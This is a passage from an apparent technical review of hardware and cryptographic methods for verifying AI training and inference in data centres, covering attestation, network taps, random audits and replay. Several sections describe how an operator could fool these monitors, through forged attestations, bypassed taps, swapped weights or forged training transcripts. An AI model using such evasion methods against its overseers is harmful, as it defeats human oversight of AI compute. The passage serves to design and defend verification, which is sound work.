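Other designs require both parties to trust the same chip, and most of them depend on attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with that key. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the hash of the approved software. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) explains that attestation can already show that processors, AI chips and network chips are genuine and have the latest security updates. An attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret and the manufacturer is honest.

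Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' training design offers two ways to monitor traffic between servers. In the stronger version, the auditor owns a passive tap on the cables. The weaker version uses an attested monitor, a SmartNIC (a network card with its own processor) that hashes the same traffic and signs the result. Many clusters could adopt the weaker version with the equipment they have, but an attacker who compromises the card's software or supply chain can falsify the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend the card for early adopters and the tap for any agreement that has to withstand well-resourced adversaries. Neither version records traffic between chips in the same server.

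A network card can also prevent a machine from sending conflicting records to different parties. *TNIC* (2025) describes a card with a small circuit between the server's memory and the network. The circuit gives each message a number that only goes up, and signs the message and number together. The server therefore cannot send one record to the verifier and a different one to an ally under the same number. Everyone who relies on the card has to trust that circuit.

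Trusted execution environments apply attestation to the computation itself. They are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia chips. The hardware encrypts the processor's memory, its links to the Nvidia chips and the links between those chips. A remote party checks one attestation from each manufacturer, and the Nvidia chips release their encryption keys only if the attestations are valid. If the approved monitoring software runs inside the protected area, the prover should be unable to tamper with it.

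Older AI chips have no protected mode, but a protected processor can supervise them. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an unprotected chip does the training. The protected processor picks some steps at random, without revealing which, and recomputes them in whole or in part. If the results differ by more than a set tolerance, the processor stops the training. When training ends, it signs a certificate that all the steps it checked followed the declared procedure. The verifier no longer has to trust the AI chip, but must still trust the protected processor.

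Taps and trusted execution environments can interfere with each other. A tap on an encrypted link records only ciphertext, which is fine if the prover stores the keys for a later audit. But a trusted execution environment hides its keys even from the prover, so the ciphertext that the tap hashed may be impossible to decrypt after the session. Cankaya reported in April 2026 that most advanced AI chips still communicated internally without encryption, but that Nvidia was moving towards encrypting everything.

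### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose a chip designed for verification from the start. Their design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, has a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects against tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, so nobody has to trust the inner workings of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the chip's total. The guarantee processor would send out only a signed statement that the work met the rules.

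Such a device could support claims that a tap on the uplink cannot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the example of proving that a chip did not perform certain operations, based on a full account of its computing time. The processor could also block forbidden work before it starts, whereas a tap only creates evidence for later.

These devices would take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chips, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips secure enough for verification to take six to ten years. Parts added to existing chips could be ready sooner, but an attacker could detach them more easily.

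Rival states would then have to agree that the guarantee processor can be trusted. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the states design it together and justify each choice, so that nobody can add a subtle weakness unnoticed. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would shut down whenever the two outputs differed. This resembles the cross-checks in the gateway, but the part that compares the outputs needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

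They also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If a factory had sabotaged n devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999^n

which is about 63% for 1,000 devices and 95% for 3,000. A state that wants to train a large model in secret would need many compromised devices, so the sample gives some protection. To steal a model, one device may be enough, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

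### Hardware attestation in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne judged that trusted execution environments were probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. Later that year, researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that both use a small device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. They work because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. TEE.fail works out secrets by observing the ciphertext, and Battering RAM does so by making several memory addresses point to the same physical location.

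These secrets can include the keys that sign attestations, and researchers have used stolen keys to forge attestations that passed verification. A verifier who received a forged attestation would wrongly believe that approved software was running in a protected area.

Software updates cannot fix the weakness, because manufacturers would have to change the processor's encryption circuits. An earlier Intel technology for consumer machines resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists a third attack on protected memory, BadRAM, from 2025.

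The problem extends to Nvidia's chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that their protected mode depends on the same security assumptions as the processor that controls them, because the protected area on that processor holds the sensitive data before the AI chip does and has full control over the chip's configuration. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of large generative models, assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described and excludes physical attacks. This is reasonable for protecting a customer's data from hackers or other customers.

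*TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded machines, such as those in cloud providers' data centres, are better protected because an attacker has to reach the memory slots. In verification, however, the suspected attacker owns the data centre and employs the guards. Attestation is then credible only if the verifier has its own guards or cameras in the building, so it needs much the same physical protection as a tap. Aarne proposes linking the chips' attestations to tamper-evident cameras and access logs that outsiders can check. Aarne adds that much of the technology exists, but that agreements could not refer to it without precise standards.

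Attestation may still be enough in less hostile settings. Petrie and Aarne think it could support domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break the hardware. It is also useful alongside other monitors, since an operator would have to forge the attestations and deceive the other monitors at the same time.

### What the tap design assumes

A tap avoids the need for a shared chip but requires extensive control over the building, starting with a guarded perimeter. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, the devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the area around the building. Sensors would also detect suspicious radio signals and sound, but would send the verifier only an alarm, to protect the prover.

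The second is that no other link exists. Somebody has to trace every cable, which is harder where networks for different purposes share switches. Several taps along one route can help reveal traffic that has taken an unexpected path. The operator might also send data without cables. Using an isolated computer's memory as a radio transmitter is among the fastest demonstrated methods, and according to Cankaya it achieved about 1,000 bits per second at three metres in a laboratory. Sending the weights of Llama 3.1 at that rate would take about 200 years, but sending a short message would take less than a second. Cankaya expects radio jamming and artificial noise to suppress most such signals at little cost. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover this defence, or signals sent through power lines or heat.

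The third assumption is that both parties can inspect the optics. Checking that a splitter contains only glass is much easier than checking a processor, and inspectors could take random samples to a laboratory for destructive testing. However, a splitter weakens the light on the original link. This matters little at the uplink, where the gateway retransmits the signal, but it is an unsolved problem for many cables inside the data centre. If the weakened light needs an amplifier, the optics are no longer entirely passive and become harder to inspect.

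Finally, the installed taps have to be genuine. The verifier could smuggle in a doctored tap, and the prover could replace a genuine one in transit. Cankaya suggests keeping the devices under surveillance from the factory to the data centre. Programmable chips reduce the risk somewhat, because a saboteur at the chip factory does not know what circuit the buyer will load onto them. The system draft does not yet specify how to secure construction and installation, although Cankaya acknowledges that a full design would need to.

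The verifier can notice when a tap is silenced, because the hashes stop arriving. If the operator instead routes traffic around the tap, the tap keeps sending correct hashes of the traffic it still receives, and all of them would pass a later check.

### Prototypes and precedents

No published test covers the whole gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips sends out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They do not regard speed as the main obstacle, because other teams have built faster versions of the separate parts. Researchers have run active wardens on links of 100 gigabits per second, with up to 200,000 connections at once. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using roughly 13% of its circuits.

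The closest commercial precedent is the German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, which uses dozens of programmable taps to record and timestamp its network traffic. Its traders have reason to hide what they do, and regulators demand complete records. A German manufacturer also sells a programmable network card approved for data that Germany, the EU and NATO classify as secret. These examples show that such hardware can be fast and can be trusted by one owner. But the exchange installs the taps in its own network, while a verifier would have to rely on a tap inside its opponent's building. Earlier active wardens also assumed that a single party trusted the device. The coin flips and the mutual checks are therefore the least tested parts of the design.

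The gateway's reliability also needs testing, because all traffic has to pass through it. Cankaya calculates that a block of chips producing 50 billion tokens a day, at $2 per million, earns $100,000 a day. A failed gateway would cut off that income, so operators would probably insist on spare devices.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, using one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. For the training design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list one of the unsolved problems as building an open-hardware tap that can keep up with full network speed. By April 2025, work on flexible guarantees had produced a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is far from a complete guarantee processor.

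About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and other organisations met in Berkeley to plan such demonstrations, at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that they discussed whether to build the first taps from SmartNICs, which are easier to experiment with, or from programmable chips, which are more secure. Cankaya described the development of demonstrations as at a very early stage and short of money and engineers.

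## Random challenges after the record is fixed

Opening every hash that the taps send would mean repeating all the data centre's work, so the verifier opens a random sample. The sample must be large enough, and the prover must not be able to predict it.

### How many records to open

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false, for example because a forbidden model wrote the answers. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k independent choices are all genuine with probability (1 − p)^k. The verifier therefore finds at least one false record with probability

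1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier opens 3,000 at random, the probability that it detects the cheating is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. If p is the fraction of records that are false, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/p checks, which is 300 if 1% of the records are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are.

The formula does not depend on the total number of records. In a similar example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% probability at any throughput. The formula allows the verifier to pick the same record twice. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing outsourced training, uses the exact version without repeats, but the difference is small. If the verifier picks ten of 200 training steps and ten of the 200 are false, the exact version gives a 40.9% chance of detection instead of 40.1%.

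Even a small sample can expose heavy cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a provider that tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work. A customer who checks ten random blocks has about a 65% chance of catching the tampering.

The size of the data centre is irrelevant only if p stays the same. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the output is the work of 200 chips, and in one ten times larger it is the work of 2,000. A job of fixed size is therefore easier to hide in a larger data centre. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a forbidden training run with 90% probability. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they would need about 24,300 inspections a year if the owner had 100,000 chips and 2.4 million if the owner had 10 million. For a run 400 times larger, they would need only about 60 and 6,000.

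The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, shows how to correct for a weaker check. If a server cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the dishonest answers, each check succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The auditor again needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting the cheating.

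False alarms make small violations harder to detect. If the check wrongly rejects one genuine record in 1,000, an honest operator will fail about three of 3,000 checks, and an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records will fail about six. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise with methods based on random sampling.

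### Fixing the record before the draw

In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design for training, the verifier picks a seed, a short random value from which a public function computes the list of positions to check. The verifier publishes a commitment to the seed before training starts. During training, the prover sends its hashes for each step, linked in a chain. When the run ends, the verifier signs the last value of the chain, which freezes the record. The verifier reveals the seed only after signing, and both parties then compute the list.

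If the prover knew the seed during training, it could compute which steps would be checked. In a run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 checked, it could carry out those 1,000 honestly and cheat on any of the other 99,000. Every check would still pass, because each one covers only whether a step correctly turned the weights before it into the weights after it, not whether earlier steps were honest.

The commitment also stops the verifier from studying the fixed record, choosing the steps it most wants to learn about, and claiming they were picked at random.

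A training run can last months, and the seed has to stay secret throughout. A bribed official or a break-in at the verifier's offices could reveal it, which would defeat the audit without breaking any cryptography. A public randomness beacon avoids this risk because the random value does not exist until after the record is frozen. The beacon is a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random value at fixed times, and nobody can predict the value unless a set number of the operators collude.

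*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents such a protocol for holders of private data, such as unpublished test questions for AI models. The holder registers hashes of all its items with several independent servers. It signs the number of the current beacon round, and the value published two rounds later picks the sample. The beacon publishes a value every three seconds, so the wait is short. A server that receives the hashes too late must reject them. As long as one of the required servers is honest, the holder cannot wait to see the draw and then backdate its registration. In some election audits, officials likewise fix a list of the ballots before a public draw picks which ones to recount.

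*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for a network in which strangers sell one another computing time, applies random challenges to individual jobs. Anyone can hash a job's receipt together with the beacon value and read the result as a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the published audit rate, say 0.01, the job is due for an audit. The network's operator therefore cannot secretly spare some workers or single out others.

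Even a perfect beacon fails if the prover gets several attempts. It could prepare five versions of the same record, for instance by reordering the items, commit to all five, and show the verifier only the one with the most favourable draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect when the verifier opens 100 of 1,000 items and ten of the 1,000 are bad. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all the bad items, and the best of five has an 88% chance. They therefore allow one commitment under each name agreed in advance. The prover could also see a bad draw, blame a server that failed to respond, and start again, so the verifier asks the servers directly which commitments they hold.

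This trick is harder with a tap, because the tap sends each hash once, while the traffic is passing. But the prover writes the manifest, and a prover who could write it after the draw would need a convincing explanation only for the hashes drawn. The verifier should therefore also receive a commitment to the manifest before the draw.

### The soundness bound

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ways a false training record could pass their audit. The total is an upper limit on the soundness error, the probability that the verifier accepts a false record. In the table, T is the number of steps in the run and k is the number the verifier samples. Each ε is the small probability that one cryptographic tool fails.

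| How a false record could pass | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| The prover opens one commitment to two different contents | T × ε |
| The sample contains none of the corrupted steps | (1 − a)^k, where a is the fraction of corrupted steps |
| The sample contains a corrupted step, but the checks inside it miss the corrupted part | k × (chance of missing the corrupted layers + chance of missing the corrupted numbers within them) |
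| A proof of a false statement passes verification | (1 + k) × ε, for one proof at the start and one per sampled step |
| The prover predicts the seed, or the verifier changes it | ε + ε |
| The function that turns the seed into a list is predictable, or someone forges the verifier's signature | ε + ε |

With 1,000 sampled steps and 1% of all steps corrupted, the second row gives a 0.99^1000 chance of sampling no corrupted step, which is about 4.3 × 10^−5, or one in 23,000. The cryptographic terms are far smaller. The earlier estimate for breaking a 256-bit hash commitment was about 2.3 × 10^−36 for one chip in a month, and multiplying it by 100,000 steps gives only about 2.3 × 10^−31. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call their audit "detection-grade" and do not claim the 2^−128 error that cryptographers often aim for.

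Opening more steps would therefore improve the audit, but stronger cryptography would barely help. With 4,605 sampled steps, the value in the second row falls to about 10^−20. Deterrence requires far fewer, since sampling 230 steps detects corruption of 1% of steps with 90% probability.

The second row is the largest only if the verifier checks each sampled step thoroughly. A model like Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, stages of computation that the data pass through in turn. Suppose a corrupted step alters a tenth of them and the verifier checks ten layers in each sampled step. The verifier misses the alteration with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. The bound multiplies this probability by 1,000 sampled steps, and the result is above 1, so the bound gives no assurance.

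The actual risk is much lower, because the sample will contain about ten corrupted steps and the prover has to escape detection on all of them. Each sampled step exposes the cheating with probability 0.01 × 0.65, so the prover escapes with probability (1 − 0.0065)^1000, or about 0.15%. That is still about 34 times higher than 4.3 × 10^−5. To get close to that lower figure, the verifier has to check most of the layers in every sampled step.

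### Bulk violations and single events

Random sampling works well against cheating that affects many records and badly against cheating that affects one. For a run of 100,000 steps, the probabilities of detection are:

| Corrupted steps | 1,000 steps opened | 10,000 steps opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | over 99.999% |

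To catch a single corrupted step with 95% probability, the verifier would have to open 95,000 of the 100,000 steps. Opening 1,000 gives a 1% chance of detection, so deterrence requires a loss of more than 100 times the gain if the operator keeps what it gained, or more than 99 times if detection wipes out the gain. Karamuk and colleagues use the second rule and find that a 10% chance of detection requires a penalty of nine times the gain. Five hidden attempts would cut that chance to 0.001% and raise the required penalty to 99,999 times the gain.

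Each training step builds on the ones before it. Xia and colleagues point out that one altered step can therefore affect the rest of the run without making any later step invalid, since the prover may compute each later step correctly from the altered weights. An operator could replace the weights at step 50,000 with those of a model it had trained secretly elsewhere, then continue honestly. The finished model would descend from the secret one, but the record would contain only one false step. The verifier would have to rely on other evidence, such as a recording from a tap on the storage cables that showed 810 gigabytes of unexplained data coming in.

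Exceeding a limit on computation usually involves many violating steps. Suppose a trainer commits to a dataset but trains on ten times as much data. Nine in ten steps then use undeclared data, so a random check of one step's input has a 1/10 chance of missing the fraud, and two checks detect it with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that detecting a doubling of the data with the same probability takes seven checks, and detecting a 10% increase takes 49.

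Other ways of hiding computation should take even fewer checks to detect. If the model has wider layers than declared, its weights do not fit the declared shapes, so opening one of them is enough. If it has more layers than declared, the declared last layer does not lead to the recorded result, and challenging any one full step reveals the mismatch. Extra training steps can be detected without opening anything, because the taps between servers count more rounds of communication than the chain has links. This check fails if the extra steps run inside a single server or rack, where the taps record nothing.

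Violations in inference can be widespread or rare. If a forbidden model writes a tenth of a data centre's answers, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But a single answer can break a rule against ever answering a certain kind of question. At 400 million tokens a second and 1,000 tokens per answer, the 200,000-chip data centre produces about 35 billion answers a day, so a random sample of 3,000 would have less than a one in ten million chance of including that answer.

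These figures apply only to work that left a record. A forbidden model that sends nothing past the tap adds no false records, so no number of random checks will find it.

### Directing checks at suspicious steps

The verifier could improve its chances of catching rare violations by first checking the steps that seem suspicious. Xia and colleagues tested this on real 200-step training runs of a model with 7 billion weights. They tampered with five steps in each run, either quadrupling the learning rate, which sets how strongly a step adjusts the weights, or skipping the adjustment. They then ranked all the steps by how unusual their reported error and adjustment size were. Their sampler takes about 80% of its checks from the top 15% of this ranking and the rest from the remaining steps.

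With the quadrupled learning rate, 19 checks gave a 90% chance of picking a tampered step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. With skipped adjustments, the three runs needed 92, 33 and 92 checks, so the ranking did worse than uniform sampling in two of them. Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers knowing which steps they had altered, which a real verifier would not know. The prover also writes the reports that feed the ranking, and could smooth them to make a false step look ordinary. Protection against a prover that knows the method therefore comes from the purely random part of the sample.

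Checkpoints also let each check cover more steps. If the prover saves its full state every five steps, the verifier checks step 34 by recomputing steps 31 to 34, which reveals an error in any of them. If the prover skipped the adjustment in five of 200 steps, ten uniform random checks have a 22.8% chance of selecting one of those five steps, but a 55% chance of recomputing at least one. The verifier recomputes an average of three steps per check instead of one.

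Xia and colleagues also performed a complete audit of a 100-step run that contained two false reports and one skipped adjustment. The verifier drew ten random targets after the record was sealed. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, for which the prover had reported an adjustment of zero. The prototype drew its randomness locally, so this audit did not test the public beacon that the full design requires.

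### Keeping records until the draw

Because the prover cannot tell which records the verifier will pick, it must be able to produce all of them until the draw. If it cannot produce a record that is drawn, the verifier must count this as a failed check. If the verifier drew a replacement instead, the prover could discard incriminating records and claim they were lost. A prover that stores only the weights from the last 100 steps cannot support an audit of the whole run. If the verifier draws 1,000 steps from 100,000, on average only one will be among the last 100.

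If the prover instead recomputes steps from occasional checkpoints, each checkpoint must contain more than the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the position in the dataset, the state of every random component, and details of the software and numerical precision. Xia and colleagues likewise save the complete state, because omitting part of it can change later steps.

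The optimiser's data takes up most of a checkpoint. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these add 3.2 terabytes to Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights, so a full checkpoint is about five times as large as the weights alone. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take about 400 terabytes over the whole run, compared with 81 petabytes for saving the weights at every step.

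Auditing the run in windows reduces storage further. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a variant in which the parties divide the run into fixed windows beforehand. For each window, the verifier commits to a new seed before the window starts, or both parties agree to use a future beacon value. When the window closes, a signed certificate fixes its part of the chain. The seed or beacon value then determines which steps to check, and the prover must answer by a deadline. Once the steps are drawn, the prover can in principle delete everything except the material for those steps, which it must keep until it has answered.

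With 1,000 windows of 100 steps and one check in each, the verifier opens as many steps as before. A single corrupted step still has a 1% chance of detection. If 1% of the steps are corrupted and spread evenly, the prover again escapes with probability 0.99^1000. If the same number of corrupted steps fill ten whole windows, the verifier is certain to catch the prover. Spreading the checks evenly over the windows is thus never worse than drawing them from the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues caution, however, that their soundness bound does not carry over automatically, because a full analysis would have to cover the timing of every window. At about one second per step, a window would close every 100 seconds, so the seeds and signatures would have to be produced automatically.

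For a service that answers customers, windows could last a week. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then store about 24 petabytes of text per window, plus whatever arrives while the last audit is under way, instead of 1,260 petabytes for a year. Weekly draws are also better at catching short bursts of cheating. If all the chips serve a forbidden model for one hour in a year, 3,000 checks spread over the year have only a 29% chance of finding it. With 3,000 checks every week, detection is almost certain, but the verifier has to make 156,000 checks a year.

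Once the prover has deleted a week's traffic, however, nobody can re-examine it with newer software, so an operator only has to evade detection by the software in use that week.

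## Checking a challenged record by running it again

Once the verifier has drawn a record, somebody has to check it without revealing its contents. Until zero-knowledge proofs are mature enough, Cankaya plans to use replay, in which the parties repeat the computation on the recorded inputs and compare the result with the recorded output. Ordinary AI chips can do this, so replay needs little new cryptography. Replay is difficult because the inputs are secret and the same computation doesn't always give the same output.

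### Shavit's scheme of 2023

Replay was already central to Shavit's proposal for monitoring training. The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware (built-in control software) of an AI chip briefly stops the chip and copies the share of the model's weights in its memory. At predictable times, the prover could swap in false weights just before the copy.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. The prover stores the copy itself, while the hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
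3. The prover gives the verifier hashes of a training transcript, which consists of the settings and random seed, the training data in order of use, and a series of checkpoints.
4. Inspectors read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips, and the prover has to name a transcript that accounts for each one.
5. The prover loads the actual transcript into a "trusted cluster", an isolated group of chips that both parties trust. The cluster compares the transcript with its hashes, reruns some segments from one checkpoint to the next, and tests whether each result comes close to the recorded checkpoint.
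6. If the transcript passes, the cluster checks the training run against the rules, for instance by measuring how well the finished model does on agreed tests.

In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. The snapshot connects the transcript to a physical chip. It contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same snapshot.

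The prover might still be able to construct a false transcript that leads to the right weights. As a crude forgery, it could claim that the snapshot contains the model's random starting weights. It could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Requiring the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed would prevent both forgeries, because the verifier could recompute those weights.

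Shavit also suggests that the prover commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will save. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training. Shavit does not find a provably secure method, and assumes that a determined prover might spend more on a forgery than on the original training.

### Forged training records

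The rerun test in the fifth step comes from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for a model's real owner to prove ownership by showing a training transcript that a thief couldn't produce. Other researchers soon learned to forge these transcripts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two common methods. A forger can choose starting weights that look random but lie close to the finished model, so that a short fake run reaches it. A forger can also construct training examples that push the weights in any desired direction, for instance by adding carefully chosen noise to real examples. Training steps forged this way can pass a rerun because the constructed data do produce the recorded weights. Another group showed on small networks that forged transcripts can support false claims about a model's training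 data.

Choi and colleagues respond by having the trainer commit to a random seed before training. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger can no longer choose either. To test whether the data really lead from one checkpoint to the next, they rerun a segment and compute

error = distance between the rerun and recorded checkpoints / average distance the weights moved

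If the weights moved a distance of 10 during the segment and the rerun ends 0.1 away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 1%. The verifier has to tolerate some error because reruns weren't exact, but this also lets a forged record pass if its error is within the tolerance.

Rerunning is expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that can cover every segment. A model usually does better on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it has never seen. They measure how strongly weights W have memorised an example d as

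M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion weights, memorisation peaked on average at the checkpoint directly after the example's segment, and then slowly faded.

The same measure gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier calculates how much M rose during the segment for each unseen example and finds the value that a tenth of these examples fall below. If the trainer used all the declared examples, far fewer than a tenth of them should fall below that value. If 4% do, the trainer skipped at most about 0.04/0.10, or 40%, of the declared examples.

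The memorisation test could help against an operator that swaps in a secretly trained model halfway through a run. Random challenges would probably miss the swap, but the memorisation test covers every segment, and the new weights would show no memorisation of the data declared just before the swap. An operator that knew about the test could try to pass it by briefly training the secret model on that data before swapping it in.

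In experiments on two language models, these methods caught all the published attacks on proof of learning, and they can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the methods are provably secure. The tests will usually miss a false transcript that differs from the true one in only a few examples, and they depend on a verifier who is allowed to see the training data and will keep it secret.

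### Inside the auditing environment

Shavit's trusted cluster requires chips that both parties trust, and rival states may never agree on such chips. Cankaya's auditing environment instead has at least three small clusters, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party, and each party trusts only its own cluster. The clusters differ in hardware, software and suppliers, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

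The verifier's challenges arrive over a one-way optical link. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a light sensor. The prover can watch the link through optical splitters and would notice any signal going the wrong way. Splitters also deliver the same challenges and secret data to all the clusters.

Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex to check thoroughly. Each party therefore combines a small, simple device, which Cankaya's draft calls the instructor, with a fast but untrusted machine, the executor. The instructor sends the executor the recorded inputs but not the recorded answer, then compares the executor's result with that answer. Even if the prover has compromised the verifier's executor, the executor has to compute the answer because it has none to copy. This protection fails if the prover, which supplies the inputs, can hide the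 answer in them.

The prover fails the challenge if it can't produce the data or if the data don't match the hash. A rerun that gives a different answer is less conclusive, because the prover may have declared the wrong settings, the equipment may be faulty, or the prover may have originally run a different computation. The parties then have to investigate. They also investigate if the clusters disagree with one another, in which case no result leaves the facility.

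A missing result can reveal secret data. The verifier's cluster could deliberately report a false verdict whenever a certain bit of that data is 1, and the verifier would learn the bit from the failed audit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on how many failed audits they will tolerate.

Researchers have built simpler systems of this kind. CIVET, developed for arms control, analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. TrustGuard uses a small circuit that sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world, repeats the processor's arithmetic, and blocks any output it can't confirm. TrustGuard's prototype is only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that a full mathematical check looks feasible. An auditing environment would have to repeat and check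 the computations of entire language models, and so far it is only a design.

### Why two runs can differ

For three different clusters to confirm the prover's answer, they have to get the same result as the prover's chips. The obstacle is rounding. Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version has 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but directly above that only every second one. The number 2^24 + 1 falls exactly between two storable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2^24. The result of an addition therefore depends on the order:

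(2^24 + 1) + 1 = 2^24

2^24 + (1 + 1) = 2^24 + 2

In the first line, rounding removes each 1 as soon as the computer adds it. In the second, the computer first adds the two 1s to make 2, which is large enough not to be rounded away. Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change the result.

A single number inside a language model can be the sum of thousands of products. The chip splits this sum into parts, computes them at the same time and then combines them, and the order of addition can slightly change the result. Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the chip's circuits fix the order for small groups of products. On Nvidia's A100, for example, one unit adds eight products to a running total. For larger sums, the order depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out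 an operation on the chip. The software chooses a kernel based on the size of the task, which depends on how many requests the chip is processing together (the batch size). The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

Most of these differences don't change the answer. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer follows from it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company showed in September 2025 that the main cause was the varying batch size.

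In 2023, Shavit attributed these differences to hardware noise, as did Choi and colleagues. If the batch size is the cause, a verifier who knows the batch size can reproduce the result. Results are truly unpredictable when parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain kernels for models with compressed, whole-number weights.

### Accepting small differences

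One remedy is to accept differences small enough to be rounding errors. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, relies on how the next token is chosen. The model gives every possible token a score, then the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the prover generated the noise from an agreed seed, the verifier can generate the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token.

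The verifier doesn't need to write the answer again one token at a time. It can feed the whole recorded answer through the model at once, which is often three to five times faster, and obtain the scores for every position. For each position it calculates

gap = highest total − total of the recorded token

Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "river" and 7.30 for "stream", and the recorded answer contains "stream". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the total for "stream" were 4.30, the gap would be 3.01, and the prover would probably have used a different model or settings. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

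Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. They then imitated a provider that saves money by storing the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the 4-bit version from the 16-bit one almost perfectly. Subtler savings, such as compressing only the intermediate results that the model keeps while generating text, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

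The test is weaker when the verifier has to accept results from several types of chip. In that case, it did not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the 30-billion-weight model's answers until the researchers counted rare large gaps more heavily. It also detected the increase when the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover.

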